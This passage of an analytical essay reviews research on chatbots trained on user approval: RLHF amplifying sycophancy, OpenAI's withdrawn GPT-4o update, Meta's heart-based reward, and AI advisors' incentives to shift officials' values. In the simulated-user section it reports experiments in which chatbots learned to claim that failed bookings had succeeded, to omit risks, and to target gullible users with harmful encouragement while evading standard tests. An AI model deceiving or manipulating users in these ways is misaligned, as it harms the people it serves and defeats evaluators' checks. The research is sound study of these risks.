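The sleep-reminder campaign that Luo and colleagues studied had longer-lasting effects. Total use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks after the campaign and then returned to normal. Use between 1 and 5 a.m. was still 3.6% higher after eight weeks. Yet the campaign boosted at most one video per person, usually less than 30 seconds long, and only 18% of the treatment group had a reminder in their feed.

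One short clip probably didn't create a new taste strong enough to explain this. That supports Luo and colleagues' view that the recommender learned from people's responses and changed their feeds. But people also played a larger share of the videos they saw in almost every category, including after the campaign. The recommender may have found better videos within each category, or people may have become more inclined to keep watching. The increase in late-night use also lasted longer than the increase in total use, which would also fit a habit of staying up.

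The experiment can't separate these explanations because the recommender kept adapting. To separate them, the platform could return some people in both groups to the recommender as it was before the campaign. If the difference in late-night use then disappeared, that would mean the changed feed had been sustaining it. If it remained, the people would have changed, and asking whether they enjoyed the late nights or wished they had gone to bed would help show whether they had developed a taste or a habit.

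## Chatbots trained on user approval

A chatbot writes its own answers, whereas a recommender picks from items that other people made. ChatGPT, Claude and similar chatbots run on language models, which first learn to predict the next word in large collections of text. Training depends on whether people like the model's answers only later, when developers train it on people's ratings.

### From ratings to a reward

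In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a score r. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

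σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

If the scores are equal, people should pick each answer half the time. The developers then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the model they started with. In the ideal case, the trained chatbot gives an answer y with a probability proportional to

p(y) × exp(β r(y))

where p(y) is the answer's probability before this training and β measures how hard the training pushes toward high scores.

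Suppose a user states a false belief, and before training the chatbot agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. If raters prefer the agreeable answer in 60% of comparisons, its score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power β. With β = 1, the chatbot agrees 27% of the time. With β = 5, it agrees 65% of the time, so a mild preference among raters has become its usual behavior. A model that reliably corrects the error has little sycophancy for training to amplify. If the chatbot had agreed only once in 1,000 times before training, even β = 5 would leave agreement below 1%.

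Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that weak training increases agreement if agreeable answers have the higher average score. Strong training can increase it even if corrections score higher on average, because a few agreeable answers with very high scores can be enough. Such gaps in score were common in their experiments and caused behavior to drift in every setup they tried. Their remedy subtracts a penalty for agreement just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level.

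A chatbot can become sycophantic in this way without changing anyone. The raters already liked agreement, and training supplies more of it.

### Paid raters and users

Developers have traditionally paid raters to judge answers using written guidelines. A rater usually judges an answer to someone else's question and has no personal stake in whether, for example, it blames that person's boyfriend. A user who presses thumbs-up is reacting to an answer about their own life, after a conversation that may already have changed what they believe or want.

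User ratings give a chatbot more ways to raise its score than paid raters' judgments do. It can adapt to what the conversation reveals about a person, and it can influence the person before they react. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that with paid raters, the model generally has no information about who will judge the answer, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. The exception is when raters hold the conversations themselves.

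Meta has trained its chatbot on users' reactions. Users of Meta AI can hold down on a message and leave a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) say they chose hearts partly because hearts are linked to retention. New users whose share of hearts on their first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% higher odds for the same difference in thumbs-up ratings.

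Meta's researchers trained a reward model to predict heart reactions from users and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. In a live test, a chatbot trained with a weight of 0.1 on hearts received 9.7% more of them than one trained without that reward, and a chatbot with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more. The tone became more bubbly, and scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Optimizing too strongly for hearts produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

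Each heart is a reaction to a single message, so this training is nearly myopic, even though Meta chose hearts because they correlate with return visits. That correlation may not be causal, since people who already liked the chatbot would be more likely both to leave hearts and to come back.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI made a similar change to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training with many reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy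 in check."

The new version flattered people and, by OpenAI's account, also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that when a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

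OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. In A/B tests, the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update based on those results and later called this the wrong decision.

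The A/B tests were unlikely to reveal the problem because they measured much the same thing as the new reward. They compared thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. A chatbot that training has made better at winning approval will score higher on a test of approval, whether its answers are more useful or only more flattering.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on the company's forum, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction.

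A longer horizon would help if people soon tire of flattery. But it also rewards any change in users that makes them easier to satisfy later, as happened with the simulated recommenders. Whether the new objective is safer depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction and whether it considers how people came to be satisfied.

The episode is good evidence that rewarding a deployed chatbot for users' approval can make it more sycophantic, although OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment. The episode provides no evidence that the update changed what people wanted. The version was available for only a few days, and the people who enjoyed its praise probably liked praise already.

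### Return visits and the choice of version

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025. Engineers had built many versions of the update and tested a handful on users. The winner, known internally as HH, gave answers that users preferred, and it made them more likely to return each day, according to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking, but the company released it.

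OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the reporters that the company looks at return visits "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to." But people also return out of habit or for companionship, so return rates are weak evidence that users are better off.

This reporting adds a second way people's behavior can influence a chatbot. A company that keeps whichever version brings people back selects for return visits, as in tests of competing feed rankings, even if no reward in training depends on those visits. The simplest explanation for HH's success is that people came back because they enjoyed its answers. To test whether HH also gained by changing people, researchers would need to follow the same users long enough to see whether their wishes changed.

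The rollback did not remove the underlying tendency. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. The company didn't want to lose GG's improvements in math, science and coding. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, a less validating model. Two months later Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Such a goal gives the company a reason to prefer versions that people use more, though it is not itself a training reward.

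### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues showed in late 2024 that training on user approval could produce much worse behavior than flattery. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training, and used language models to simulate its users and rate its answers. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot to favor the kinds of answers that received strong approval and avoid those that received strong disapproval, then ran the next round with the updated chatbot.

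| Conversation | What led to higher ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful desire the user already had | Encourage it |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | No mention of the failure | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | The user doing it and enjoying it | Leave out the risks |
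| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Endorse even extreme views |

The chatbot earned higher ratings in the therapy and political conversations by satisfying wishes or opinions that users already had, and in the booking conversations through a false belief. The advice conversations come closest to giving the chatbot a recommender's incentive to influence users, because users began undecided about an action and rated later messages more highly if they had taken it. Training made the chatbot much better at getting users to act, but it did this by withholding information about risks, so the users' values may not have changed. Williams and colleagues also call this setup unrealistic.

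They also tested a version of the therapy conversations in which only 2% of users approved of harmful encouragement and the rest gave sensible feedback. The chatbot learned to recognize the 2% from context and encourage their harmful behavior, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This earns the highest possible score because it wins approval from the 2% without losing any from the other 98%. The descriptions of the susceptible users hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without that hint.

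Such a chatbot is hard to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, it scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better but sometimes backfired. In the booking conversations, this filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but led it to discourage people from traveling.

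These experiments show that training can teach a chatbot to identify and exploit susceptible users if their ratings reward it and their messages distinguish them from other users. They can't show how many real people would give such ratings, because the researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users. Most conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behavior did not increase further, so the experiments provide little evidence about slow changes in a person.

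The evidence from real people is milder. Williams and colleagues describe a study from about the same time by Wen and others, in which training on human ratings made models better at convincing raters that wrong answers to factual and coding questions were right. Since then, rewarding heart reactions at Meta and thumbs ratings at OpenAI has changed deployed chatbots in the expected direction. Neither case shows a chatbot singling out susceptible people.

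### Experiments on sycophantic advice

Agreeable advice can affect ordinary users too. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first compared 11 language models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions or plans 49% more often than the humans did. The Decoder gives an example from the study in which someone had hung trash on a tree in a park without bins. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors were supposed to take their trash home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

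Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, and read one reply. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to receive advice that either endorsed their actions or did not. The table shows the estimated effect of endorsement, in points on seven-point scales.

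| Outcome | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

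When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received critical advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Telling participants that the advice came from a human instead of an AI made them trust it more but made no detectable difference to its effect on their judgments.

Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral group because people often took neutral replies as approval. Part of each effect may therefore come from criticism making people less sure of themselves, and the table can't show how far endorsement moved them from where they would have been without advice. In the live chat, nobody established who had been right in the participants' own conflicts, so some participants may have had good reason not to apologize. The preprint of the same name (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adds that the researchers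 asked for ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, partly to avoid distressing people.

The results are strong evidence of an incentive to be sycophantic. A chatbot would get higher ratings by endorsing people, and probably more return visits, although participants reported only an intention to return. The results don't establish an incentive to change people. Participants may have preferred the agreeable advice simply because it was pleasant to read, and the experiments don't show that those whose judgments shifted most were the most eager to return.

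The change in users also looks more like a change in belief about who was at fault than a change in preference. Cheng and colleagues measured all the effects right after the advice, so they may have faded by the next day.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has looked for such effects in everyday use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a conversation disempowering if it moves a person toward false beliefs, toward value judgments not authentically their own, or toward actions that conflict with their values. The second is the closest to a preference shift. Transcripts seldom show what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these distortions. A language model rated each relevant conversation on a four-level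 scale, from none to severe.

| What was distorted | Severe potential | Signs that distortion occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

Anthropic published the figures for severe potential in its summary of the study. The last column also includes conversations with only moderate potential, so its figure for actions is slightly higher than the severe one. These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind.

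In the worst cases, Claude confirmed people's theories that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete messages to partners or family members, which people sent and then regretted, with some writing afterwards, "It wasn't me." Most of these users had asked for verdicts or scripts and accepted them with little resistance. This suggests that Claude was largely giving people what they already wanted, though that desire may have grown over earlier conversations that the researchers did not connect to the same person.

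The severe rates are approximate. The model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, a one-level error can confuse moderate with severe. Finding no distorted value judgments is also weak evidence that none occurred. The method could detect one only if the person recognized it and said so in the same conversation, and someone whose values had shifted might not see a problem.

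Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share fell well below average when there were signs that a person's actions or value judgments had actually been distorted. This is partly a matter of definition, since the signs included expressions of regret. People who had adopted false beliefs, however, still gave above-average ratings.

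That exception is a problem for any plan to fix sycophancy by asking users for ratings later. Delayed ratings would penalize a message that a user regrets sending, but not a false belief that the user still holds, and they might even reward the false belief.

High ratings give a developer that trains on them an incentive to produce such conversations, but they don't show that Claude's training encouraged these conversations. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a person's judgment, generated 32 answers to each and used the reward model to select among them. Selecting from more answers neither substantially raised nor lowered the rate of disempowering ones, so this reward model didn't favor them as users' ratings did, but it didn't reduce them either.

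Among the conversations that users rated, the share with disempowering potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether Claude had changed, people had begun to confide in it more, or different people were leaving ratings. Anthropic reports that sycophantic behavior has declined across generations of its models, so a change in users or topics is plausibly part of the explanation.

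### After the chatbot changes

Studies that follow people for longer have mostly measured wellbeing. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, but lonely or distressed people may have talked to it more. The two reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. These cases show how serious the harm can be, but not how often the chatbot caused the crisis or whether it changed what a person valued.

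The replacement of GPT-4o gives rough evidence of which preferences persisted after a more validating chatbot stopped being the default. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. They still wanted a warm chatbot, perhaps because months of conversation had created an attachment, or perhaps because they had always wanted such company and first found it in ChatGPT. In either case, their wish influenced the product. In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT could act like a friend again, and by late November customers could choose a "friendly" personality.

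## AI advisors on moral and policy questions

An AI advisor is an AI system that people consult about what to do. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026), 27% of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff told the Penta Group that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, describes officials using language models to summarize evidence and suggest policies for achieving a given goal.

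An official can't tell from an answer whether an AI advisor is more like a Go program or a recommender system. That depends on how engineers score its advice. They might train one advisor to make accurate forecasts and another to give answers that officials like, and both could recommend the same policy in the same words.

### Three ways to score an advisor

Engineers can compare an advisor's forecasts with what happens. Suppose an advisor gives a probability q that a new junction will reduce accidents. A common score, the squared error, is (1 − q)² if accidents fall and q² if they don't. If the advisor's best estimate is 0.8, reporting 0.8 gives an expected error of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, while reporting 1 gives a higher expected error of 0.20. This score rewards accuracy, whatever the user hopes to hear.

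If engineers score the user's forecast instead of the advisor's, the objective is no longer fixed, because it depends on how the user responds to the advice. In the City Manager Game, an experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants make a forecast, see advice from an AI or a human expert, and submit a final forecast. Suppose the best forecast is 100 and a participant starts at 80 and moves halfway toward any advice. An advisor scored on the accuracy of its own forecast reports 100, which leaves the participant at 90. An advisor scored on the accuracy of the participant's final forecast does better to exaggerate and report 120, because the participant then ends at 100.

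Scoring an AI advisor on its forecasts can also give it an incentive to steer decisions. If officials build only one of two projects, engineers can check only the forecast for that project. An advisor that is 80% sure of its forecast for one project and 95% sure for the other has an expected squared error of 0.16 if officials build the first and about 0.05 if they build the second. It would therefore score better by steering them toward the more predictable project, regardless of which would do more good. Engineers can avoid this by testing the advisor on past decisions whose results it hasn't seen, since it can't influence those decisions.

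Engineers can instead score the advisor on the user's approval or return visits, which makes its objective human-dependent and brings the risk of sycophancy.

Engineers can also ask experts to rate the advice, or check it against written principles such as "state the main costs" and "don't hide uncertainty". An advisor could learn to impress the experts, but it can't raise their ratings by changing the user unless the experts take the user's reaction into account.

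| Score | Can changing the user raise it? | What the score may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the advisor's forecasts | Only if the user's decisions affect which forecasts engineers check, or what happens | Whether a result is worth its cost |
| User's approval or return | Yes | Whether the advice was good |
| Written principles or expert ratings | Usually not | Whatever the principles or experts overlook |

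Today's general-purpose chatbots don't fit neatly into one row, because developers combine several kinds of score. A chatbot that gives policy advice may therefore have part of a recommender's incentive, even if no one designed it to influence policy.

### A choice between two road plans

Suppose a transport official has to choose between two plans for making roads safer. Plan A prevents ten deaths a year at a yearly cost of $200 million. Plan B prevents six at a yearly cost of $80 million. Choosing A over B prevents four more deaths for another $120 million, so the cost of each further death prevented is

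(200 − 80) / (10 − 6) = $30 million

Let t be the most the official would pay, in millions of dollars, to prevent one death. Plan A is then worth 10t − 200 to the official, and plan B is worth 6t − 80.

| Official's threshold, t | Best choice by that threshold |
|---|---|
| Below 13.3 | Neither plan |
| Between 13.3 and 30 | Plan B |
| Above 30 | Plan A |

A program with a fixed objective can forecast deaths and costs and compute the $30 million figure. It can't determine whether that amount is worth paying, because no later count of deaths would show that an official's threshold was too high or too low. The program doesn't score higher by changing the threshold, but the official still has no answer to the moral part of the question.

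Now suppose engineers score an advisor on how often officials accept its recommendation. It has to recommend the same plan to every official, and their thresholds are spread evenly between $10 million and $40 million. If it recommends A, 33% of officials accept, compared with 56% if it recommends B.

If a conversation can move an official's threshold by up to $6 million, the advisor can increase acceptance of its recommendations. It recommends B, raises the thresholds of officials who would have built nothing, and lowers the thresholds of those between $30 million and $36 million. Acceptance rises from 56% to 87%, and the entire increase comes from changing what officials would pay to save a life.

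An advisor that could learn each official's threshold and tailor its recommendation would not need to change anyone's values. It could recommend whichever option each official already preferred, and everyone would accept. The incentive to change values is therefore stronger when an advisor has to win over a divided committee or can't easily tell what someone values.

The advisor could also change what officials believe. An official with a threshold of $25 million per death prevented prefers plan B. If the advisor falsely claims that plan A would prevent 12 deaths instead of ten, each further death prevented appears to cost $120 million / 6 = $20 million, and the official switches to A without any change in values. A later count of deaths might expose the error. If the advisor had instead persuaded the official to pay $31 million per death prevented, there would be no comparable figure to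 check.

Written principles would remove the incentive to move the official's threshold, but they might replace that threshold with one set by experts. If experts decided that a prevented death is worth $15 million, the advisor would recommend B to everyone. If the principles only required the advisor to explain the $30 million figure and the main arguments on each side, it could get the highest score whichever plan the official chose.

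### Moral advice from ChatGPT

In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, 2023). Its answers sometimes supported the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it, depending on the wording of the question.

A week later, they showed these answers to 1,851 people in the United States, who then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem. In one version, a person can switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. ChatGPT's advice changed judgments in both versions. In the bridge version, 63% approved of pushing the stranger after reading advice in favor of the sacrifice, compared with 25% after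 reading advice against it.

Most participants didn't recognize this influence. Eighty percent said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, yet participants' hypothetical judgments also differed according to the advice they had read.

The percentages make the size of the effect look more certain than it is. Krügel and colleagues analyzed only the 767 people who later correctly identified both the advice and its source, and these people may have paid more attention to it. Nobody judged the dilemma without advice, so the experiment didn't measure how far either answer moved people from their own views. ChatGPT later began recognizing the trolley problem and stopped taking a side.

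A follow-up, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), tested whether people had responded to ChatGPT's reasons. Some participants read its recommendation about the bridge with the supporting argument, and others read only the recommendation.

| ChatGPT's advice | Approved of pushing, argument included | Approved of pushing, argument removed |
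|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice one person | 70% | 77% |
| Do not sacrifice anyone | 27% | 23% |

The argument made no detectable difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice offers people an easy way out of a dilemma, whoever gives it and whether or not it comes with reasons. The arguments were short and fairly shallow, so better ones might have had more effect. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found that, across 1,925 participants, ChatGPT's advice affected decisions about as much as expert advice did, but it had little effect on some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions.

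Conversations can have a longer-lasting effect when a chatbot is trying to persuade. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their rating. The chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above the middle of the nine-point scale and for strictness if it was below. For four other acts, the person had a conversation that did not touch on morality.

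| Conversation | Rating before | Rating right after | Rating two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot always pushed toward the middle, but people who give an extreme rating often give a more moderate one the next time even without persuasion. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation. But the neutral conversations are an imperfect comparison, because ratings of the acts they covered started near the middle and could move less in that direction.

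The change in judgments was still present after two weeks, which is good evidence that it wasn't momentary, although some participants may have remembered their latest rating and repeated it. The experiment doesn't show whether participants' broader values changed. Someone who becomes more lenient about one manager might have thought of an excuse for that case and still care as much about fairness. Teng and colleagues could have tested this by asking about new acts that raise the same moral issue.

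*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) tests whether a language model's moral influence extends beyond the dilemmas people discuss with it. Participants worked through moral dilemmas with one of two language models with different moral programming, or joined a control group. They then rated public policies and reported how willing they would be to vote for them. A difference between the groups' policy ratings would show that the influence carried over.

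### Temporary shifts in value priorities

Values can also shift when a chatbot isn't trying to persuade anyone. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured values directly with a questionnaire in which people rate how much they resemble short descriptions of people. The researchers compared the importance of personal values, such as achievement and independence, with that of social values, such as security, tradition and concern for others.

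In the study, 200 US adults each considered three real dilemmas that people had posted online. One poster, for example, had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live. For each dilemma, participants wrote advice and then completed part of the questionnaire.

Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 of the 200 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models had instructions to help with reasoning, but not to recommend a decision or promote any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

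People who had talked with a model shifted toward personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points more on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) than those who read the summary. This was mostly because they gave more weight to achievement and similar values. Their concern for others hardly fell. The difference had almost disappeared by the end of the third dilemma, which everyone worked on without AI.

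Rahman and colleagues suggest that the models may share a Western emphasis on personal achievement, but they didn't test this explanation. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than reading the summary, so some of the shift could have come from people thinking about the dilemma for longer.

No one was training the models on participants' answers, so if the models caused the shift, this was side-effect influence. The shift was too brief to count as a lasting change in values, but it could still matter if someone makes a decision during those few minutes. An official whose threshold rose from $28 million to $32 million for the length of a meeting would choose plan A, and the choice would affect the public long after the threshold had returned to normal.

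### Political persuasion by chatbots

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues deliberately gave some chatbots an objective that depended on changing people's views. Their three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

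The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This increased the persuasive effect of two openly available models by 2.3 points on average. The effect of one of them, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points.

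Unlike the recommenders on live platforms, this system demonstrably chose its output for its effect on people. But the researchers built that influence into its objective, so the result doesn't show that an advisor trained on approval would learn to do the same.

The chatbots seem to have worked mainly by changing beliefs. Chatbots told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those simply told to be persuasive. Those told to appeal to people's moral values did worse than those simply told to be persuasive. Conversations with more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, though the claims were not always true. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but didn't become detectably more persuasive.

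Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month after conversations with one of the models, GPT-4o. As with views on the minimum wage in the YouTube experiments, people's opinions can change without their values changing.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025) reports similar results from experiments around three national elections and a Massachusetts ballot measure. In the US presidential experiment, which had more than 2,000 participants, talking for about six minutes with a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. Effects were larger in Canada and Poland, and roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month.

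Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ in a real campaign. People can resist an advisor when they know its motives. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot changed fewer minds about economic questions when people thought it was politically biased. An official who thinks an advisor is neutral may be easier to influence than the participants in these experiments.

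AI has also continued to become more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts. An advisor with a human-dependent objective would therefore be well able to act on its incentive to influence people.

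### Advice compared with no advice

Most of these experiments compare one kind of advice with another or test chatbots that are trying to persuade. To learn what ordinary advice does, researchers also need a group that decides alone. Conlon and Schwardmann included such a group in an experiment with about 1,500 US adults and 30 kinds of decision (*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 2026). In one task, participants rated their support for a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. In another, similar to the road example, they stated how much society should pay to cure a disease affecting 100 people.

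Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone, after talking with an ordinary chatbot, or after talking with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's side.

Despite this, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together after talking with the ordinary chatbot. Without AI, their choices differed by 1.03 standard deviations on average. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, while the more sycophantic one had no detectable effect. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected AI advice to push people further apart.

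The best explanation is that the chatbot gave people useful information along with the flattery. In tasks with a correct answer, it made their answers more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. In moral tasks, the gap between people's answers shrank by a similar amount, but the researchers had no correct answer to compare them with. Two people who move closer together on how much to pay for a cure may both have learned something, or may both have adopted the chatbot's assumptions.

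The experiment also gives some reassurance that using approval as an objective may discourage extreme flattery. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, although that difference could be due to chance. These results don't show that approval rewards good moral advice, because participants had no better way than the researchers to tell whether their moral choices had improved.

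### Experiments with officials and policy staff

Officials might respond differently from the public, since they have more expertise and have to justify their decisions. So far, research with officials has focused on whether AI tools are useful. *Learning from AVA* (2026) evaluates an AI research assistant for people in policy and international development. The assistant is designed to decline to answer when it lacks evidence. A development bank recruited 2,764 people, and the researchers gave a randomly chosen 80% of them immediate access.

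Only 11% of the people with access (243 of 2,212) completed the final survey, compared with 22% of those without access (121 of 552). The people who completed it may have differed between the groups, so it is hard to attribute any difference in their answers to AVA.

*How Ensembling AI and Public Managers Improves Decision-Making* compared how public managers and an AI assessed 2,000 real job candidates and found that combining their judgments might reduce ethnic bias. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (de Silva, 2026) registered a trial in Sri Lanka of whether an AI tool helps government officials use evidence in policymaking. The trial is due to run until January 2028.

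These studies concern evidence, usefulness and bias, but don't establish whether officials' values change. A pension experiment suggests a way to find out. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) randomly gave 400 South Korean employees one of two AI recommendations for investing their pensions and measured how much of the difference between the recommendations appeared in their final choices.

Researchers could do the same with the road plans. They would give all the officials the same forecasts, then have one advisor argue to some of them for a threshold of $20 million per death prevented and another argue to the rest for $40 million. If the two groups' final thresholds averaged $26 million and $32 million, the difference between the groups would be 30% of the difference between the advisors. To see whether the change lasted, they could ask the same officials months later about a hospital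 or a flood barrier, with no AI to consult.

### Where the comparison with Go breaks down

An advisor that never changed anyone's mind would be useless, so influence alone is not a fault. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle's commentary in Science, describes an ideal in which voters and policymakers weigh the evidence and are persuaded by the better argument. Argyle adds that this works only if they have reliable information about many positions. Chatbots can help provide that information. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that people learned as much about political topics from chatbots as from searching the web.

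Following advice without hearing the reasons for it can be reasonable. A Go player has good grounds to take KataGo's unexplained moves seriously, because the program wins. ChatGPT had no comparable track record on the trolley problem, and it gave contradictory advice when the question was reworded. People followed its recommendations as readily without reasons as with them, which is therefore more worrying than a Go player's trust in KataGo.

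Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, there may be a correct answer to whether a government should pay $30 million to prevent a death, just as there is a fact about who has won a game of Go. But training an AI requires a score that engineers can compute, as they can from the rules of Go. Moral realists disagree about what the moral facts are and how to discover them, so their view doesn't provide such a score.

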